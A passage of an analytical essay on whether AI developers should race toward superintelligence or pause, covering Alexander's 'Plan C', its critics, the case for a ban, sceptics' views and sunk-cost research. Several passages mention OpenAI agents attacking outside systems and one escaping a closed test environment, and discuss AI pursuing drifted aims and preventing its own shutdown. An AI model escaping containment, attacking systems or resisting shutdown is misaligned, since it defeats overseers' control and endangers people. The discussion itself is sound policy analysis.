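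Many people building superintelligence accept that someone else would build it if they didn't, but they see this as a problem for governments to solve rather than an argument that the race is a good idea. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

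### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, a growing number of people who feared superintelligence were calling on developers to stop without waiting for such an agreement. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in the AI industry, opposed them in "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). As Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander attributes three demands to this position: companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others will race on; their employees, including safety staff, should quit; and a country that comes to see the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects its rivals to continue.

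Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. In an earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocked an opponent who hears every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to let China win. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it survives through what he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) restates Plan C in four steps. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one system safe. Finally, they release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies catch up.

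Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while Plan C needs leading companies whose staff care about alignment. Alexander argues that if everyone who worries about alignment resigns, Plan C loses the people who would carry it out. He even thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely. American opinion is not obviously the obstacle to Plan A, and his pessimism about the plan doesn't rest on it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. China would still have to agree, and each side would need a way to check on the other.

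Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, supports Alexander with a more conventional argument about competition. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety is expensive, whether a company pays for more monitoring or delays a release, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford it. If the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. He also thinks it is far too early for a pause. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, partly because it couldn't yet survive without people to run the physical economy. He expects that pausing today's models would one day look as silly as OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless.

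Decker's last point is that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, any more than we can prove that we understand one another's words. He concludes that a pause until AI is safe would really be a permanent stop. But the same uncertainty is a difficulty for Plan C. If the careful companies can't tell whether their system is safe, their pause ends when a rival gets close, however much work remains. (Decker's post carries an advertisement for the AI company Mechanize, which he says has no influence on his views.)

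### A pause that lapses if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that hardly any sensible advocate of stopping wants what Alexander describes. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products. If other companies don't pause too, it resumes training. The company therefore loses only the time it spent waiting, offset by whatever its alignment teams achieved in the meantime. This plan answers the worry that safety-minded people would scatter and leave the field to others.

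Irving thinks a company would find it no easier to promise "we will stop if you stop" than to pause on its own, because the promise obliges it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses on its own can also define the pause to fit its teams and projects, and work out a shared definition with others later. But it faces the same ambiguity when it has to decide whether to resume. A rival might announce a pause and continue small experiments, or define "frontier" so that its next model doesn't count. The company would then have to judge whether this was close enough to a pause, while its investors pressed it to say no.

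Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes much the same for a country. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is an objection to an open-ended pause, but under Lifland's plan the negotiations would test whether that prediction about China is right.

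For Alexander's purposes, a lot depends on how much of its lead a company would use up in such a test. A company six months ahead could pause for one month and keep most of its lead even if no one else paused. A company only two weeks ahead could lose first place, but it also has almost no lead to use under Plan C.

### Good intentions on every side

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects more to the form of Alexander's reasoning than to his forecast. The reasoning behind Plan C is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good ones, and that we must therefore build it before the others do. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan that openly nationalistic American technologists have, although Alexander's tone is far more humane. People on both sides of most conflicts sincerely believe they are right, so a Chinese developer who feared American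 domination could adopt Plan C unchanged.

Buterin makes the point with a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. A race for superintelligence looks symmetric, since it rewards whoever has the most chips and the best engineers, and these aren't reliable signs of good judgment.

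The history of the leading laboratories gives this objection some weight. OpenAI was founded in 2015 to be a better alternative to Google. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic because they thought they could do better. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder may have been right about the others, but each new lab also added a competitor, which made it more likely that someone else would build superintelligence if any one of them held back.

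One developer might really be the safest, even though every developer can make the argument. But Buterin's objection does undermine a developer's reliance on its own opinion of itself. A claim to be the better actor needs support that a sceptical rival could check. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. This is at least the right kind of evidence, though it can show only how the company behaves now, not what it would do with a decisive advantage.

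Alexander told Buterin that he favours bargains in which everyone wins, which is why his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He rejects the idea that, when bargaining fails, the next step is to press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander dislikes much about both American parties, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask them to drop out of an election. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because otherwise bad people would dominate it. He concedes that none of these analogies is perfect.

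### Whether the builder's purpose excuses the building

Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thinks Alexander's comparisons omit the main danger, that the better side's own project could kill everyone. He offers three other comparisons. In the first, citizens arm themselves to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In the second, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a worse country is doing the same. In the third, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's. In each case, Pace asks whether one should support the better side or condemn both.

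Pace's cases identify a weakness in Alexander's. A Ukrainian victory would not in itself risk destroying Ukraine and everyone else, and a country can deter attack with nuclear weapons that it never uses. Under Plan C, a lead in superintelligence is useful only when its holder releases the system. However, Pace's first two cases are about what an outside government should do when it has the power to stop everybody. Alexander's argument is about a world in which Plan A has failed and nobody has that power. Pace's last case, about the employee of the company that changes course, is closer to the dispute.

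Mowshowitz writes that if people are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop and tell others to stop, and anyone who continues needs a very good reason. Strict versions of this view are deontological, meaning that they judge some acts wrong whatever would happen otherwise. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but building superintelligence in these circumstances seems to him to break the kind of rule deontologists have in mind. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, though he doesn't think it obviously follows that every person or group should prepare for both plans. He expects reasonable forms of stopping and raising the alarm to help both plans, since a resignation can also frighten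 the remaining companies into taking more care.

Philosophers have long debated the argument that someone else would do it anyway. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and could get a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, seems bound to tell him to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

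Someone who thinks George should take the job can still doubt that the argument applies to a company that follows Plan C. George does good by working slowly, but the company has to work faster than its rivals for years and does good only if it slows down at the end. Until then it adds to the danger as much as any competitor, and possibly more if the others are copying it.

### What one developer's withdrawal would change

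Anthropic once held back while others went ahead. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, and had used it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint therefore seems to have delayed the race by months at most, which supports the view that someone else would build it. The episode also counts against the fear that a company that waits once will never catch up, because Anthropic was in front four years later.

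The effect is larger when the leader withdraws. If it is six months ahead and stops, nobody will exceed its level for about six months, unless its departing staff or customers speed up the others. So a developer can't claim both that its lead is long enough to make superintelligence safer and that its withdrawal would not delay superintelligence. A developer with no lead would have no extra time for safety work.

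Followers might also slow down without a leader to follow. They learn from a leader's publications and former employees, and some train their models on the outputs of its models, a technique called distillation. Often they only need to know that something works. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had built it. DeepSeek might have developed R1 without OpenAI's example, so we can't tell from this case how much time it saved by following. Nobody has measured this effect well for the whole field, but Amodei's admission that leaders accelerate the field suggests that the effect isn't trivial.

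This example uses invented figures to show how these considerations combine. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and the others would need a further nine months if they had nobody to copy. If the leader withdraws, superintelligence is delayed by a year. If it stays and uses its whole lead for safety work, it gets three months of work on a nearly finished system. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if the leader launched as soon as it could. Safety research reduces that risk at the rates in Bostrom's scenarios, which are 5% a year before the system exists and an annual rate of 70% in the first months afterwards. The table adds a case in which research is faster before the system exists.

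| What the leader does | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| Races and launches at once | 20% |
| Races, then spends three months on safety | 14.8% |
| Withdraws, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year | 19% |
| Withdraws, and research cuts the risk by 25% a year | 15% |

If research goes at the slower rate, racing is less risky on average as long as there is at least a 19% chance that the leader will really stop and use up its lead. At the faster rate, that chance has to be about 96%. The example assumes that all developers are equally careful, so the case for racing is stronger for a leader who is more careful than its rivals.

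Alexander and Decker's argument therefore depends on safety work being much more productive at the end than it is now. Amodei, in his case for pacing, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If he is right, a year of delay now would also be valuable, and saving it for the end would gain less.

Whether the leader would stop is harder to judge, because the evidence comes from much easier cases. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, and spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points. These examples show that companies will sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. But a company can delay releasing a model without delaying work on the next one, and OpenAI launched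 ChatGPT while it was still preparing GPT-4.

Anthropic's two steps of November 2026 come closer to what Plan C requires, since they affect development itself. Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these steps. If Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for research, throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in training the next model would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though the modellers think this figure is slightly too low. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The modellers estimate that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and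 the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Spending a lead at the end, as in Plan C, would also require three things at once. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes them in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The leading companies would have to recognise the critical point, agree to stop there, and know how far behind their secretive rivals were. If they overestimated the gap, a less careful company would launch first.

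Lifland doubts that the American lead over China is long enough to make the technology safe, even if the lead is used well. Amodei writes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the United States could be first but would not have enough time to make its system safe unless China also agreed to wait.

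## The case against pursuing superintelligence now

If Lifland is right about how long safety will take, even the most careful company can't build superintelligence safely, and it matters much less who builds it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further: they think that a superintelligence made with today's methods would kill everyone, and that every country should therefore stop trying to build one.

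Other critics doubt that superintelligence is coming, or that it would achieve much of what its builders promise, and they think the effort takes money from tools that already work. Their view of the technology contradicts that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but both groups want the companies to change course.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building it soon would be "a death sentence" if developers used anything like modern methods and understood AI as poorly as they do now. He and Yudkowsky don't claim that nobody could ever build safe superhuman AI.

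Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with the claim that AI systems are "grown rather than crafted". An engineer writes each line of ordinary software for a reason. A large language model consists of billions of numbers or more. A training program adjusts them slightly, over and over, in whichever direction improves the model's score. The developers understand this procedure, but they can't read the resulting numbers as they would read code. If a model lies to a user, nobody can find the faulty line and delete it. Few researchers dispute this part of the argument.

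Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers can't reliably choose a superintelligence's aims. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same behaviour during training. The book compares this with evolution. Our ancestors' liking for sweetness led them to energy-rich foods, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An observer of early humans would hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's aims to depart from its training in similarly strange ways. It could kill people without hating them, because most aims are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with nobody around who could switch the system off.

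Engineers usually deal with problems like this by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. But they can safely test only AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, and they then have to trust that the results hold for AI that is strong enough to do so. If a flaw appears only in the stronger system, that system can stop engineers from fixing it. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs and which sometimes fails despite years of careful work.

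On this view, a better developer or a longer lead would help very little, because nobody has a method that works. MIRI holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90%. The book proposes an international ban under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. The ban would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI.

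Some people who worry about AI have argued for building it faster. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt. Altman made this argument in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea "suicidal" on the book's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become far more efficient. They argue that a system that needed much of the world's computing power might work out how to run a thousand better ones. They add that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which undermined his own argument.

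The weakest part of the argument is the claim that there will be no useful warning. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside systems support the view that developers don't fully control what their models aim at. But people survived the attacks, and OpenAI could pause and study what happened. If AI becomes more powerful in small steps, developers may be able to learn from many such failures before one is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual change can still be too fast. Human intelligence developed gradually from our point of view, but too quickly for other animals to adapt in any meaningful way. The progress of 2026 strengthens this answer because it leaves developers less time between one warning and the next system, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to set a system's aims.

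Specialists who are less certain of disaster also lack a method they trust. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence next year, and Ege Erdil, who expects it later, disagreed about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem pretty nice. Good behaviour is encouraging if it comes from aims that would survive a great increase in power, but much less so if the models simply have little to gain yet from behaving badly.

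### Waiting while the choice is still open

A person can reject most of this argument and still think it is too early to build superintelligence. If humanity waits, it can build superintelligence later, but it can't undo its own extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 about developing wild land. When one choice is permanent and people expect to learn more, waiting has added value because it lets them use what they learn.

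To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a world with safe superintelligence is worth 100, a world without it 50, and extinction 0. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that present methods are safe and a 20% chance that they would kill everyone. If the methods are safe, waiting ten years lowers the value of the outcome by 5 points because the benefits arrive later.

| Choice | Methods are safe (80%) | Methods are fatal (20%) | Expected value |
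|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, learn which is true, then decide | 95 | 50 | 86 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 95 | 0 | 76 |

In this example, building now is much better than never building, but waiting and learning is better still, as long as the delay loses less than 12.5 points. The example doesn't assume that disaster is likely.

However, the delay is worthwhile only if people learn enough from it. If the methods are fatal, ten years of research must have at least a 40% chance of revealing this; otherwise, building at once would have been better. By Amodei's account, researchers can learn much more from current models than from those of 2023, which strengthens the case for waiting.

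The 5 points also obscure a disagreement about who is harmed by waiting. People who die during those ten years lose the option, which is why Bostrom's calculations often favour a short delay. Waiting also keeps the choice open only if rivals wait too and the delay doesn't become a permanent ban.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call to wait is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support.

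More than 50,000 people had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote its standard textbook. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

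The signatories agree on the prohibition but not on what should come after it. Bengio says that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", we must learn to design systems that are incapable of harming people. Russell says the proposal simply asks for adequate safety measures, so it is not a ban in the usual sense. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral.

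Nobody has specified who would judge whether scientists agree, or how large a public majority would be enough. The scientists have to agree that the work *will be* done safely, so a sound method isn't enough if they distrust the company using it. Neither condition depends on what China does, although a prohibition in one country would raise the difficulties about rivals that Alexander describes.

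Christiano proposes a narrower condition that a company could meet by itself. He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He asks for much less than the signatories do, since a company could have excellent security and still not know how to control its models.

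### Doubts about the prize

The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates who signed, had estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Someone who expects so little benefit from AI has less reason to accept even a small risk in pursuing it.

A draft philosophy paper, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), applies this doubt to superintelligence itself. It criticises the proposal to accept more damage to the climate now, by building power-hungry data centres, because superintelligence will repair it later. The paper's first objection is that intelligence doesn't run along a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives, so a system may be brilliant in some respects and useless for the task at hand. A machine with every ability at its maximum might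 solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its answers could come too late. A more limited machine is easier to imagine, but it might lack an ability the problem requires.

The paper's other main objection is that a superintelligence may be unable to solve problems such as poverty and climate change, which persist partly because many people would have to act against their own short-term interests to solve them. A solution has to persuade those people, be morally acceptable and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist. This is a good reason not to postpone climate policy. But technology sometimes removes the conflict of interest, as cheap solar panels have done in many places, and the paper acknowledges that a superintelligence might find something similar. The objection also has little force against the medical promises of Bostrom and Amodei, since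 a failure to cooperate isn't why cancer persists.

The paper also gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. A system that solves problems people can't would need the freedom to set its own goals and make its own plans, and it could use that freedom to adopt goals that are bad for us. On this account, the most useful kind of superintelligence would also be among the most dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Engineers invent a method and turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to reorganise their work around those products. Electric motors had done little for productivity nearly 40 years after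 Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. Turning a method into a product can also be slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car can't learn by crashing millions of times, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

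Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that what matters is power over the world, which people have always increased with tools, and that AI is one more tool. AI alone should therefore be compared with people working with AI. In chess the human partner no longer adds anything, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, people can control advanced AI with familiar methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

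They also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about policy. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating it in fewer hands. The magazine Persuasion published both sides of the same debate. Andrea Miotti called for a treaty to ban superintelligence, and *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replied that his scenario was a persistent trope of science fiction.

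### What the progress of 2026 changes

Sceptics make claims about what AI will be able to do and about how fast society can put it to use, and people often confuse the two. The events of 2026 have weakened many of the claims about ability but few of those about use.

In December 2025, *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) described the systems attracting all the money as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". Within a year, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* makes the more careful claim that fluent language gives us no good reason to expect scientific creativity. That was reasonable at the time, but it is hard to maintain after the proof. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist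 Cal Newport states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. He may be right, but fewer people who follow the field closely would now say so with confidence. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis, though they hadn't predicted that progress would stop. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that their framework would hold even if it happened. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improvement, and he considered what would follow if a company achieved it within a year. He still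 denied that superintelligence would follow automatically. He argued that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and that nobody knows how to check creativity. He also thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries. Mathematical results from the following months count against that last judgement, although a proof is the kind of answer a computer can check.

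He had better evidence on use. His team measured the reliability of AI agents released over about two years, which includes whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A business can't hand over its accounts to an agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to set the pace of change. They also reported that expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading AI agents produced in their tests.

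But slow institutions don't protect people from every danger. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals before it helps anyone, while an AI system that escapes its developers could do harm without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI, but the OpenAI agent that escaped from a closed test environment in September had not been deployed. AI companies can also adopt their own inventions quickly, as they have with AI-written code. If benefits arrive slowly and the worst dangers can arrive fast, the sceptics' economics makes pursuing superintelligence look like a worse gamble, unless they are also right that control is fairly easy.

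Slow adoption may also reduce the harm of waiting, depending on why adoption is slow. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. If trials can begin only after a superintelligence discovers the drug, a two-year pause still delays the cure by two years. But if hospitals and regulators need 15 years to prepare for such drugs, and can do so during the pause, the pause may not delay treatment at all. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, which would bring forward the benefits of any AI, including the AI that already exists.

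### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Critics who fear superintelligence and those who doubt it both argue that people could get much of what they want from less ambitious AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and prefers controllable tools. Donovan wants more funding for specialised tools that have already helped in fields from science to photography.

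AlphaFold is the standard example. Google DeepMind built it to predict the shapes of proteins, which researchers use in designing drugs, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* describes it as a narrow system with superhuman ability. In 2024 the general models behind chatbots were far less capable, roughly level with an unskilled person. It was reasonable then to expect specialised programs to do scientific work, with chatbots limited to simpler tasks such as writing emails.

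Developers can reply that general systems have been catching up with and overtaking specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with programs made for mathematics. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with general-purpose language models. This fits a broader pattern that researchers call the "bitter lesson", in which general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise in one subject. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is true of methods but not that it is true of products. They point out that social media recommendation systems use general learning methods but still require about a million lines of other code.

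AlphaFold also had unusual advantages. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and each prediction had a definite right answer. Few medical questions have comparable data. Choosing which disease process to target, or explaining an odd trial result, draws on many fields, and a general system is better suited to that.

But this reply is an argument for general AI, and superintelligence goes well beyond that. The models that companies already sell are general. Narayanan thinks they could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as people make them reliable, connect them to existing systems and change the rules that prevent their use. If so, a country that stopped at today's models would still get much of the economic benefit. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that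 researchers should put more effort into AI that helps people work and less into AI that replaces them, which requires neither a narrow system nor a superhuman one.

Today's models are a weaker substitute for superintelligence for someone who hopes to live for centuries. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, tools that gave everyone 20 more years of life would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 96%, because nearly all of the gain from superintelligence comes from ending ageing. Narrower AI would have to achieve a large part of that gain to change his answer much, and nobody knows whether it could.

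It is also hard to write a rule that separates the useful systems from the dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that was superhuman at hacking and biology but mediocre at everything else would fall outside that description, though, as Pachocki observed, it could still be very dangerous. A stricter rule would cover that system, but might also cover the general systems most likely to help with medical research.

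## How past investment and commitment can carry a project past its reasons

The arguments for racing and for waiting both assume that people would change course if their reasons changed. According to the momentum explanation, a project can continue after the reasons for it no longer hold. Researchers in other fields have found several ways this can happen, some of which don't require anyone to make a mistake.

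### Experiments on sunk costs

Researchers call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. The psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known early experiment on it, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. Business students played an executive who had $10 million of research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. After choosing, they read the results of the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek report in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that students who learned their first choice had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose choice had done well gave it 46.0%. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice themselves.

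Armstrong and colleagues object that the students couldn't tell which division would earn more from the next dollar, so neither answer was an error. When they repeated the experiment with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design, they didn't find the effect. Averaged over seven comparisons, students whose choice had failed gave it 54.1% of the new money, and those whose choice had succeeded gave it 55.2%. Later replications haven't settled the matter. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022, while *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

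*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the other classic experiments. In one, the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre paid either the full $15, $13 or $8, chosen at random. The price couldn't affect how good the plays were, but over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. The sample was small and the result only just significant. The writer Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, quotes critics who knew of no replication.

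Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on an aircraft that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would still have spent the last million. Only 10 of 60 students in another group would have spent a million to start such a project against the same rival. In another test, students who had already invested put the aircraft's chance of financial success at 41%, and students who hadn't put it at 34%. A committed builder's optimism is therefore weaker evidence of a project's prospects than it looks, because the commitment may have produced some of it.

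However, the two versions of the aircraft story differ in more than the money already spent, since one project is nearly finished and the other hasn't begun. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the two separately. They asked 226 business students how likely they were to approve the next million dollars, and the average answers were:

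| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

The money already spent made almost no difference. The students wanted to finish things. That may be sensible when little remains to be done, but here too a competitor was already selling a better product.

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, removed this complication and used real money. Their subjects counted letters in blocks of text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They could then swap it, at no cost, for a ticket with a 20% chance, and 23% of them refused. Among people who had received the worse ticket as a gift, only 7% refused. So some people stick with a plainly worse option because they have worked for it, but most don't. The evidence on effort is mixed, though. Bogdanov et al. (2026) note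 that an earlier finding about mental effort failed several direct replications.

Across about 100 measured effects, sunk costs shift people's choices by roughly half a standard deviation on average, a moderate effect. The results vary widely, and most come from hypothetical scenarios, often with students. Economics courses don't seem to help much. In Arkes and Blumer's study, students who had just learned about sunk costs in class did no better than the others. Arkes and Blumer thought the motive was a wish not to appear wasteful. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, found this wish again in a sample of 659 people, but in one scenario the effect was only about 60% of its original size.

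### The dollar auction

Escalation can also occur when everyone ignores sunk costs. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) follows the bidding between two players. If A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25, A loses 20 cents by stopping, but gains 70 cents if a bid of 30 wins. B then faces the same choice. The table shows the bidding when each bid is five cents above the last.

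| Own last bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping | Result of one more bid, if the rival then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
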